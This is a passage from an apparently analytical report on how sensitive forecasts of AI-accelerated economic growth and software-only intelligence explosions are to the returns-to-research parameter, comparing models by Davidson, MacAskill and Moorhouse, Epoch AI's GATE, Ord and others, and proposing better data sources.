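The table shows the results when β is halved and when it is doubled, with λ and the initial growth rate unchanged. The last column converts the gain into years of progress at 1.25 percent.

| β | r | Productivity after ten years | Equivalent ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 0.16 | about 7 times higher | about 150 years |
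| 2.4 | 0.31 | about 33 times higher | about 280 years |
| 1.2 | 0.63 | about 600 times higher | about 515 years |

All three values produce more than a century of progress in the decade, so the headline claim holds even if β is far off. It would fail only if β were above about 7.7, or r below about 0.1. The level of productivity is much more sensitive, since a fourfold range in β produces a 90-fold range in the result. A forecast of "more than a century" is therefore much safer than a forecast of a specific multiple.

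MacAskill and Moorhouse give about 50 instead of 33. They say they found it numerically but don't describe the method. They probably calculated in yearly steps. Raising effort fivefold at the start of each year and keeping it at that level all year makes productivity about 49 times higher. In the exact solution, effort rises continuously, so most of each year's research happens at a lower level of effort. The same shortcut would explain why they estimate that effort must roughly double every year to fit a century into a decade, while the exact solution requires it to grow about 2.2-fold. Neither difference affects their conclusion.

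The result also depends on λ, even when r is held constant. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1.6, productivity rises about 15-fold, and with λ = 1 and β = 3.2, it rises about 48-fold. Both pairs give r ≈ 0.31 and fit the same historical growth rates.

A bigger problem is that λ has to stay constant while research effort rises ten-million-fold, a range far beyond any historical data. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a different equation, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which technology growth is proportional to the logarithm of research effort. They choose the units so that one percent more effort still raises progress by 0.75 percent at the start, and they leave out rising difficulty. A ten-million-fold rise in effort then lifts technology growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent. They concede that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear", particularly with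 rising difficulty included.

The logarithmic version is worse for the claim than that comparison suggests, because growth reaches 19.6 percent only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold every year, technology growth rises linearly and averages about 10.5 percent. Total progress over the decade is then equivalent to about 70 years at 1.5 percent, even though research never gets harder. Doubling β therefore does not change the conclusion, but a different assumption about how millions of simultaneous researchers would duplicate one another's work reverses it.

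### What moves the Full Takeoff Model

Davidson tested each input to the Full Takeoff Model by moving it from a conservative value to an aggressive one and leaving the others unchanged. Open Philanthropy published his ranking of the inputs by their effect on the length of takeoff:

1. the computing power needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks
2. the gap between that requirement and the requirement for 20 percent of tasks
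3. λ, the immediate response of progress to more research effort
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than other work
6. how much the tasks that AI can't yet do hold back research
7. how far extra thinking time can substitute for a larger training run

Returns to hardware research are not among the seven. Epoch AI, which ran the simulations, describes the analysis as superficial, and the ranking partly reflects how wide a range Davidson gave each input. He was very unsure about training requirements, so he gave them a wide range that could change the result a lot.

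It also makes sense that the size of the gap matters more than the returns to software research. The length of takeoff is roughly the gap divided by the speed at which effective compute grows, and software is only one contributor to that speed. Davidson's simplified calculation leaves out AI's own contribution to research. In it, developers cover the first factor of ten in his 10,000-fold gap by moving more of the world's chips into the largest training run. Effective compute then grows about 2.5-fold a year, so the remaining factor of 1,000 takes about 7.5 years. Doubling the software r from 1.25 to 2.5 would raise software growth from 31 to 62 percent a year and cut those 7.5 years to about 5.6. Reducing the gap to 100-fold instead would cut the whole takeoff to two or three years.

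This comparison probably understates the effect of r in the full model, where better returns also increase what automated researchers achieve. Even so, takeoff lasts only a few years, too short for technology's full long-run response to appear. That would explain why λ ranks above the returns to software. It also fits the absence of hardware from the ranking, since hardware has a high r but its progress responds slowly to new spending.

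Lower training requirements speed up takeoff in two ways. The gap can't be larger than the distance between today's largest training run and full automation, so an easier target means a smaller gap. And if AI needs less compute, developers will be using a smaller fraction of the world's chips when takeoff begins, which leaves them more room to scale up quickly. Davidson reran the 10,000 simulations with a median requirement of 10^31 operations instead of 10^36. The median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7, and the 90th percentile from 12.5 years to 6.1.

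The same inputs dominate the date of full automation:

| Training requirement (operations, 2020 algorithms) | Gap | AI could automate nearly all cognitive work by |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 1,000-fold | 2038 |
| 10^36 | 10,000-fold | 2044 |
| 10^39 | million-fold | 2050 |

A millionfold change in the requirement moves the date by only 12 years, partly because the gap widens at the same time. With a wide gap, AI starts speeding up research long before it can do everything. For comparison, Davidson's faster rate of software progress would bring the date forward by two to five years.

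Differences of a few months between runs mean little. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports a median takeoff of 3.6 years and a median date of 2045 for full automation, while Davidson's summary reports 2.9 years and 2043. This 0.7-year difference in takeoff length is more than half the effect of cutting the median training requirement 100,000-fold.

This sensitivity analysis doesn't test what happens after full automation, when the software r matters most. Rising investment would eventually lead to full automation even if the software r were below 1. Davidson thought that software progress would then more likely than not speed up by itself on a fixed stock of chips, but his default r of 1.25 is only a little above the threshold of 1.

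### What moves GATE

In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report GATE's predictions with its default settings and with several obstacles added. By default, world output can grow by more than 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent a year requires AI to automate about 50 to 70 percent of tasks. Making tasks harder to substitute for one another usually does not prevent explosive growth.

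Potlogea and Ho then switched on three obstacles together. The planner valued research at a fraction of its true worth, thought there was a 50 percent chance that automation would stall at 30 percent of tasks, and could not move displaced workers to other tasks. With all three obstacles, growth was 12 percent a year at 40 percent automation and still became explosive around full automation. They had expected the obstacles to matter more.

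No published run varies λ and β themselves. In the nearest test, Potlogea and Ho made the planner undervalue research tenfold, so that it treats each research dollar as ten cents. By itself, this barely changed how much the model invests in AI in 2025. The result is weak evidence about how much the returns matter, because the default λ is only 0.14. At that value, a tenfold cut in research spending slows progress by only 28 percent (10^−0.14 ≈ 0.72), so the discount has little effect on the progress the planner expects.

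The defaults are low because Epoch AI converted them from returns on research labour to returns on research spending. According to *GATE*, earlier work put r at about 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Epoch AI took λ = 0.4 from the computer chess data and chose the β that reproduced each r. It then multiplied λ by 0.35, because it assumed that 1 percent more research spending buys only 0.35 percent more research labour. This lowered r to about 1.8 for hardware and 0.44 for software.

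The conversion makes sense for software, because the estimates behind the 1.25 are mostly based on counts of researchers. For hardware, it seems to make the same adjustment twice, because Davidson's 5.2 measures how chips responded to research spending and so already reflects whatever share of the money failed to buy more research.

The conversion has a large effect on software progress. GATE starts with software efficiency growing by 70 percent a year. To keep up that pace, research spending has to grow by 56 percent a year if r is 1.25 and by 160 percent a year if r is 0.44, even before software gets close to its ceiling. A user who restored the original returns would therefore see software progress last much longer on the same budget. (One table in the paper lists 0.0625 as the default λ for software, which would cut r to 0.2, but the calibration uses 0.14.)

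A rough calculation from GATE's own inputs suggests that this wouldn't change its conclusion about explosive growth. The computing needed to replace a worker ranges from 10^15 operations a year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest, and a dollar of hardware performs about 10^18 a year. A digital worker that spread its time evenly over all tasks would need about $48,000 of today's chips. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth can become explosive without any technological progress if a digital worker costs less than about $15,000 and people save a fifth of their income. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it implies that chips and software together have to improve only about threefold, which would take a little over a year at GATE's initial rates of progress.

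The returns probably matter more for how soon AI can do all the tasks, because that depends on training runs far larger than today's. Like the Full Takeoff Model, *GATE* identifies the gap in training compute between the start and the end of automation as the main influence on takeoff speed. Both models therefore make takeoff depend heavily on a quantity that is even harder to estimate than r.

GATE's timing deserves little trust in any case. With the default settings, it predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, while the largest commitment they mention for comparison is $500 billion. They present their results as qualitative. GATE also provides almost no information about a software-only loop. They note that software in GATE could improve by several factors of ten in a year only if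 the whole economy grew at an absurd rate, such as more than 1,000 percent.

### Which verdicts depend on the returns

The whole-economy forecasts use a low r of 0.32 but have the most room for error, since that is about three times a fixed share of 0.1. Davidson and Houlden's labour return of 1.2 is much higher, but a fall of 17 percent would bring it to the threshold. The table compares each model's value with its threshold and with alternatives from the estimates already described.

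| Model | Value used | Source of the value | Threshold | Would a plausible alternative reverse the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2021), full automation | r ≈ 0.32 | Bloom and colleagues' US data | about 0.11 | No for r from 0.14 to 0.8. Yes if people remain essential to most production |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, full automation | r ≈ 0.32 | Bloom and colleagues' US data | the fixed share | No if the fixed share is 0.1. Yes if it is about a third |
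| MacAskill and Moorhouse, a century in a decade | λ = 0.75, β = 2.4, r ≈ 0.31 | Bloom and colleagues' US data | r of about 0.1 | No for β from 1.2 to 4.8. Yes if progress rises only with the logarithm of effort |
| Full Takeoff Model, length of takeoff | r = 1.25 for software, about 5 for hardware | Davidson's fits to past spending and progress | none | No, but the length changes |
| Full Takeoff Model, software-only loop afterwards | r = 1.25 | the same software fit | 1, or higher if experiments need chips | Yes |
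| Davidson and Houlden, software-only loop | labour return of 1.2 | computer-vision estimate with five adjustments | 1 | Yes. It is about 0.7 if compute is two thirds of research input |
| GATE, explosive growth | r ≈ 1.8 for hardware, 0.44 for software, per dollar | Davidson's hardware fit and Erdil and colleagues' software estimates | none, because growth levels off | Probably not, but no published run tests it |

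## Whether economy-wide returns apply to automated research

In the US record, technology eventually rose by about 0.32 percent for each 1 percent rise in research effort. Forecasters who put this number into a model of an automated economy assume that it will still hold when AI systems do the research. The inference needs four premises:

- AI research effort counts like human effort, however many AI systems work at once.
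- λ and β keep their values far outside the range in which economists measured them.
- An average over all fields describes the fields that AI speeds up.
- Research keeps using labour, equipment and computing power in the old proportions.

All four are doubtful, but some of the errors would make 0.32 too high for automated research, and others would make it too low.

### A million copies of one researcher

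When research effort grows steadily, as it has in the US, an error in λ matters little. But AI could raise effort far more suddenly. The table shows the effect of a lasting 100-fold jump in effort under two pairs of values that fit Bloom and colleagues' growth rates equally well.

| Effect of 100 times more research effort | λ = 1, β = 3.1 | λ = 0.4, β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress just after the jump | 100 times faster | 6 times faster |
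| Technology after one year | 79% higher | 10% higher |
| Eventual level, compared with no jump | 4.4 times higher | 3.3 times higher |

The eventual levels are close because r is similar (0.32 and 0.26), but the first year is completely different.

The same problem affects forecasts for software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, average estimates from three fields of AI research and get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They calculate that if software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, full automation would make progress ten times faster within about 1.5 years. But a λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, so it doesn't allow for duplicated work. With the λ of 0.4 from computer chess and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 4.5 years. Software would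 also have to improve about a billion-fold by then, instead of a few hundred-fold, and might reach its limits first.

AI researchers could duplicate one another's work more than people do, because copies of one model have the same training and tend to have the same ideas. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) imagines that every copy of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is as smart as Einstein. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might still have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. Copies also have advantages over people, since they can share code and experimental records without years of training, and they presumably won't leave to start a competitor.

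Even a low λ implies that enough researchers could produce any rate of progress. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to build and test each change before they know what to try next. His model therefore caps how much research effort can be productive at once. The cap rises as tools for dividing and coordinating the work improve.

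Suppose r is 1.5 in the software-only loop, and 1 percent better software allows 1 percent more AI researchers but raises the ceiling by only 0.8 percent. Once the ceiling limits research, each round of improvement is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as large as the one before, so growth still accelerates. If the ceiling rises by 0.5 percent instead, the multiple is 0.75 and growth fades. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually limited human research more than this ceiling has. If he is right, past data contain very little information about the ceiling, whether they come from one field or the whole economy.

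All of this assumes that better AI is equivalent to more researchers of the same ability. Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If AI becomes smarter as well as cheaper, a 1 percent improvement in AI could increase research effort by more than 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues weight researchers by pay, but there are no wage data for weighting an AI that is better than every human researcher.

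AI effort also counts for less if people still have to do some of the steps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that research capacity can reach with unlimited computing power:

maximum research capacity = L / (1 − a)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the human staff, a is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below one. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks and σ is one half, capacity can rise at most 100-fold. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, a 100-fold rise would eventually make technology 4.4 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, which is a very large but one-time gain.

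### Exponents outside the range of the data

From 1930 to 2015, US research effort rose 23-fold and total factor productivity rose about fourfold. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario, research effort rises ten-million-fold in a decade. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations relating research effort to growth against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in an intelligence explosion.

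Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, asks what happens if the equation has a different form. He starts from the software-only loop, in which the absolute improvement in A each year is proportional to A raised to a power. He calls this power r, but it equals 1 + λ − β. In terms of the returns to research,

Ord's exponent = 1 + β(r − 1)

r and Ord's exponent pass 1 at the same point but differ elsewhere. For λ = 1 and β = 3.1, r is 0.32 and Ord's exponent is −1.1. A software-only loop with these values would slow down, and efficiency would grow roughly as the square root of time.

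When the exponent is constant and above 1, A becomes infinite by a particular date. Ord shows that this depends on the power-law form. Suppose instead that

yearly rise in A = k · A · log(A)

The growth rate then rises forever, but A is finite at every date. This could happen if each AI researcher contributes slightly more when there are more researchers to learn from. Ord admits that a little duplication or rising difficulty would prevent this.

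Still, the example shows how misleading a measured exponent can be. Suppose this equation is true, and A has reached about 22,000 and is growing at a continuously compounded 100 percent a year. Ord's exponent, measured at that moment, would be 1.1. If it stayed at 1.1, A would become infinite in ten years. Under the true equation, the growth rate would rise to only about 270 percent a year in that time.

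Ord concludes that returns measured over a limited range can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the equation. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a singularity. Returns that are too low today don't rule one out, because they could improve later.

His broader objection is that the usual equation treats improvement as continuous, although an AI system needs time to produce a better successor. He calls this the generation time. If each generation takes at least three months, no more than 40 fit into ten years, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity. A singularity requires infinitely many generations in a limited period, so the generation time must shrink fast enough. Halving it each round is fast enough, but shortening it from one year to a half, a third, a quarter and so on is not, because the total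 time grows without limit.

Ord doubts that generation times can fall close to zero. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up while they fall and then settle at a fast but steady rate. For example, if each generation is 20 percent better and the generation time falls from a year to a month, growth rises from 20 percent a year to about ninefold a year and stays there until other limits slow it. This weakens the case for a singularity much more than the case for very rapid progress. As Ord points out, even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of AI progress every year.

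Extrapolating the US estimate is much safer in whole-economy forecasts than in a scenario where AI compresses a century of research into a decade, because whole-economy forecasts stay much closer to the historical data. For example, in a fully automated economy with λ = 1, β = 3.1 and no fixed inputs, research effort increases about 90-fold and technology triples while output growth rises from 10 to 30 percent a year. That increase in effort is about four times the one in the US record, but the increase in technology is smaller than the one since 1930. Technology grows by only 2 to 6 percent a year because most of the output growth comes from accumulating machines and AI workers.

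### Fast and slow fields behind one average

If research effort grows at the same rate in every industry, the economy's r is the average of the industries' values, weighted by their shares of spending. Suppose one industry has an r of 2.5, as semiconductors do when Bloom and colleagues measure progress by TFP. If it makes up 2 percent of the economy and r is 0.28 everywhere else, the average is

0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.28 ≈ 0.32

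A low economy-wide r does not imply low returns in a small industry that AI might speed up first. But high returns in that industry may add little to total output. If the industry's research effort rose 100-fold, its technology would eventually improve 100,000-fold. Total output would rise by about 26 percent if customers kept spending 2 percent of their money on the industry's products, but by only about 2 percent if the elasticity of substitution were one half, as in Jones's example of infinite software.

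Slow fields also get more weight in economy-wide returns over time. For example, an economy might be split equally between a fast field with r = 1 and a slow one with r = 0.2, with research effort growing by 4 percent a year in both and an elasticity of substitution of one half between their products. As the fast field's products get cheaper, people spend a smaller share of their income on them.

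| Years from the start | Fast field's share of spending | Economy-wide r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 31% | 0.45 |
| 100 | 17% | 0.33 |

Each field's r stays the same, but an economist who looked only at the total would find that research was producing less and less. If AI sped up both fields, this shift would happen faster. Even a perfectly measured average over the past 85 years could therefore be too high for an automated economy, because the future average will give more weight to slow fields.

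Some evidence suggests that uneven progress has already held back US productivity. *Bottlenecks* (2024) argues that a new product often needs several inputs to improve at the same time. Better engine software and safety sensors cannot produce a breakthrough in cars if the other parts do not keep up. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), in a blog summary of the research, quotes an estimate that US manufacturing productivity would have grown twice as fast between 1997 and 2007 if productivity growth had remained as even across industries as it was from 1977 to 1987.

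AI could worsen or reduce this imbalance, depending on which fields it helps most. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones 2025) identifies three things that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the field's progress. All three could differ greatly between software design and cancer drug research. If AI mainly speeds up software, which already improves quickly, the gap will widen and the economy-wide r will probably fall. If it helps lagging fields most, r could rise.

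### More researchers without more experiments

The US figure of 0.32 is a return to all research spending, but AI could multiply the amount of thinking without adding laboratories or equipment. Chan and colleagues define r as the return to labour alone, and their sources put it at between 1.2 and 1.9 for AI research. Comparing these figures directly with 0.32 is misleading because the return to labour alone should be lower than the return to all inputs.

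Equipment is a small part of much human research, but it could become more important. If it accounts for 5 percent of the input and the elasticity of substitution is one, the US figure falls only from 0.32 to about 0.30 when only labour grows. But if the elasticity is one half and equipment stays fixed, even unlimited researchers can raise research effort no more than 20-fold.

AI research uses far more equipment, mainly chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for a software-only loop to accelerate depends on how easily researchers can replace experimental computing power:

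| Elasticity between researchers and computing power | Growth accelerates on a fixed stock of chips if |
|---|---|
| above 1 | r > 1 |
| exactly 1 | r × (researchers' share of research input) > 1 |
| below 1 | β < 0 |

The last condition, a β below zero, would mean that each improvement makes the next percentage gain easier and that even a constant number of human researchers would produce accelerating progress. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, so an elasticity below 1 would nearly rule out a software-only explosion, however high r was.

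One study estimates the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. As computing power became cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies used much more of it per employee. In the basic version of the model, this gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

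The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more computing power, so cheaper chips do not necessarily allow more experiments. The estimated elasticity is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

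Both estimates depend on weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no separate record of experimental compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for experiments as for training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem in the version with large experiments, which holds training compute constant and therefore fixes experimental compute too. Only the number of employees can then vary, so the near-zero estimate means little more than that staff numbers barely responded to relative prices. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

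The basic version's result is not robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing power in another way, the elasticity falls from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although they describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar. With data only from 2020 onwards, the estimate is 1.49, but its standard error of about 0.67 is too large to show that the true value is above 1.

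Another question is what the extra computing power has contributed so far. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of these gains by removing individual innovations from a small model and measuring how much more computing power it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. With other published estimates added, the total gain at small scale was still below 100-fold.

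Larger models explain much of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design at several sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. An early Transformer's advantage is about 350-fold when extrapolated to the training compute of a typical notable model in 2023. A better balance between model size and training data adds another factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

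If the right measure of researchers' progress without more computing power is a gain of less than 100-fold, r has to fall by more than half, because 100-fold growth is less than half of 22,000-fold growth in logarithmic terms. An r of 1.5 would fall below 0.7. Davidson and Houlden made a slightly smaller reduction for the same problem, multiplying r by 9/16.

Whether there is any measured progress at all can depend on the choice of comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers with the same design. Their efficiency advantage grows by about 63 percent a year over LSTMs but stays at a factor of two over a standard Transformer. Dividing these growth rates by the same growth in research effort gives a positive r for the LSTM comparison and zero for the Transformer comparison.

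These results do not show that algorithms would stop improving if the supply of chips stopped growing. A company with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover something as important as the Transformer and already have enough computing power to benefit from it. The experiments also used models with no more than 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are long extrapolations, and they leave out reinforcement learning and other methods that have become important since then. But if large gains appear only in large models, researchers without growing computing power may find those gains harder to notice and to use.

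### What the economy-wide record includes

Forecasters of total output still have good reasons to start from economy-wide estimates. The US record covers 85 years and many generations of technology, while the software estimates cover 4 to 21 years. A long record averages out temporary booms in particular fields, although it cannot separate λ from β.

TFP also reflects obstacles that sector data leave out. An algorithm can become twice as efficient without making anyone more productive, because firms first have to adopt it, workers have to learn new methods, and other products may have to improve before it is useful. Someone who forecasts output from software returns has to estimate each of these steps separately. The economy-wide r already includes their effects, to the extent that they limited productivity in the past.

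That last condition matters because the obstacles may not stay the same size. If AI multiplies software research while clinical trials and construction continue at their old pace, these slow steps will hold back growth more than they did in the twentieth century. They may hold it back less if robots can also run trials and build factories.

The economy-wide estimate fits best when machines can do everything, because extra output then pays for laboratories, experiments and factories in every field, as well as for more AI researchers. It fits worst at the start of automation, when AI mainly does software research. In that period, software would probably improve faster than an r of 0.32 implies, while total output responded more slowly.

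## Better sources for the returns parameter

AI systems do not yet do all the research in any field, so every value of r for automated research is inferred from other evidence. These inferences would be more reliable if they drew on records from AI companies, experiments, or events that changed research funding for reasons unrelated to science. The table compares these sources with panel data on companies or fields, which many existing software estimates use.

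| Source | What it can identify | Main weakness | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' spending and staffing records | r for AI software, and how much each input contributes | Omits research done elsewhere, and can't separate λ from β | Mostly private |
| Controlled experiments | λ, and how well researchers can replace computing power | Short, and much smaller than the largest training runs | A few small ones |
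| Sector panels | r, and sometimes λ and β | Companies hire when they expect progress | Public, but with few observations |
| Changes in public research funding | The causal effect of research on national productivity | Government research is very different from AI research | Decades of US data |

A forecaster could combine these sources to estimate β, which neither could supply alone. If company records gave r = 1 and an experiment gave λ = 0.5, then β would be λ/r = 0.5.

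### A calculation from company data

Cunningham and colleagues put numbers into their condition for a software loop to accelerate:

r × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of capability to algorithmic efficiency) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues get r from the balanced-growth shortcut. For efficiency, they use a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues that the algorithms behind language models become three times as efficient every year. Staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research staff and computing power for experiments both triple every year. Efficiency and effort then grow at the same rate, so r = 1.

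Research effort grows at the average growth rate of its inputs, weighted by each input's share of spending. This weighting is based on the assumption that companies spend efficiently. A company that gets more research from an extra dollar of chips than from an extra dollar of salaries will buy more chips until both produce the same amount. At that point, 1 percent more of an input that takes 30 percent of the budget produces 0.3 percent more research. Companies don't publish these shares, but if every input triples, effort triples whatever the weights are.

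The estimate of how capability responds to training compute comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score for each AI model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes its method. Across models, the score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so tripling the compute adds about 7 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency improves a model as much as doubling its training compute, so the same 6.5 points would apply to each log unit of efficiency.

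Each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15 percent, since 1/(1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

There is almost no direct evidence on this response, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from two dates. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding tool Claude Code, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold gain in a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (a system card is the report a developer publishes about a model). Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gives

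ln(4)/16 ≈ 0.09 per point

This is well below 0.15. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, research effort would have had to rise about 12-fold.

### How much the 0.09 can bear

The 0.09 is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in another survey, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reported only 1.4-fold to twofold gains, which would give 0.02 to 0.04 per point. The fourfold figure also measures how much AI helps people with their own work, but research needs computing power as well. If staff account for a third of research input and the elasticity of substitution is one, making them four times as productive raises research effort by only about 59 percent, or 0.03 per point.

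The comparison is also loose because the survey accompanied Mythos Preview, while the 16-point gap is for Opus 4.8. The estimate falls as the gap grows.

But an average over 16 points can hide a much stronger response at the end. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last nine points, the response over those points would be 0.15. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, but seems to be getting stronger and could reach the threshold soon.

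The calculation also leaves out some feedback that would make acceleration easier, such as efficiency gains in running AI and revenue that buys more chips. But AI may get better at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making code run faster, without getting better at choosing what to research, which would make acceleration harder.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate the response of research effort, from spending on the computing power that runs AI researchers:

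response of research effort = γ × (share of research spending that goes on running AI)

Here γ (gamma) measures how many extra copies of an AI researcher a one-point improvement is worth. Existing studies imply a value between 0.15 and 0.3, so one point is about as useful as 15 to 30 percent more copies. With r = 1 and γ at 0.3, acceleration would require spending at least half of the total research budget on running AI. If γ is 0.15, spending the entire budget on running AI would not quite be enough.

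No company publishes that share, but it has been changing fast. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have been 1 percent or less at the start. If running AI averaged 5 percent of research spending over those months, research effort would have grown about 2.2-fold instead of 1.7-fold. With efficiency growth unchanged, the shortcut would give an r of about 0.7. That figure would be unreliable too, because such a sudden rise in effort violates the shortcut's assumption of balanced growth.

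### The verdict depends on r

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 0.15 holds only for r = 1. The table uses their formula to calculate thresholds for other values of r. Of the thresholds in the table, they report only the one in the threefold row. Research inputs still triple every year in every row except the first, which uses the economy-wide estimate directly.

| Basis for r | r | Required response per ECI point | Equivalent rise in research effort over 16 points |
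|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.32 | 0.48 | about 2,200-fold |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year | 0.37 | 0.42 | about 790-fold |
| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 0.83 | 0.18 | 19-fold |
| Efficiency grows threefold a year | 1.0 | 0.15 | 12-fold |
| Efficiency grows sixfold a year | 1.6 | 0.094 | 4.5-fold |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 2.1 | 0.07 | 3.2-fold |
| Efficiency grows 20-fold a year | 2.7 | 0.06 | 2.5-fold |

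A fourfold gain in research effort is enough for acceleration only if efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year. At tenfold growth, the required response falls to 0.07, below the estimate of 0.09, so the same evidence about AI's usefulness implies acceleration.

The economy-wide value is the wrong one for software. It makes the threshold so high that the formula would rule out acceleration even if AI had made research a thousand times more productive.

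The growth rates of 1.5 for small models and 2.5 for large models come from Gundlach and colleagues. The tenfold figure, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, comes from Epoch AI's newsletter post *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho gives it there as his personal best guess and says it might change from day to day. The figure covers all of training, including the stages after the main training run. His 80 percent interval runs from twofold to 50-fold, which would put the threshold between 0.24 and 0.04.

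The other two rows come from a single dataset. The main statistical model in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives sixfold growth, while a simpler regression gives 20-fold. As a check, the paper looks for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and this comparison gives a central estimate of tenfold. So with the response of research effort at 0.09, the choice of statistical method determines whether the model predicts acceleration.

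Comparing two models directly can give a badly wrong rate of progress when they came out close together. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in one month, which would compound to more than 200-million-fold in a year. Ho treats such cases as outliers.

An r of 2.1 also assumes that the measured inputs include everything that produced the measured output. Much of the tenfold gain may come from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. Nobody has published a good data series for that spending. If it has grown faster than threefold a year, an estimate of r that counts the gains from data but omits the spending will be too high.

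Capability scores alone can't determine r, because different combinations of efficiency and compute growth can produce similar scores. With the 6.5 slope, the index would rise by about 17 points a year if efficiency grew threefold and training compute grew 4.5-fold annually. It would rise by about 15 points a year if efficiency grew tenfold and training compute didn't grow, but r would be twice as high. The first case matches the long-run trend in training compute, but Ho thinks capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in compute. Outsiders have few reliable compute figures for models released since 2024.

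### What developers could publish

Companies could settle much of this with records they presumably already keep. Cunningham and colleagues ask for training compute since 2024, which would distinguish between the two histories above. They also ask for research spending on each of staff, data, experiments and running AI, and how each has grown. Staff figures would ideally separate senior from junior people and researchers from engineers, because total headcount at a growing company includes many people who do no research.

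A company that didn't want to reveal its spending on each input could publish its total research spending and its own price index for those inputs. Dividing the spending by the index gives research effort. No existing index would work, since the price of computing falls quickly while wages don't.

To estimate how research effort responds to AI capability, Cunningham and colleagues want to know what share of a company's technical advances its AI systems produced. Surveys of time saved are a poor substitute because a researcher can save hours on work that adds little to the final result.

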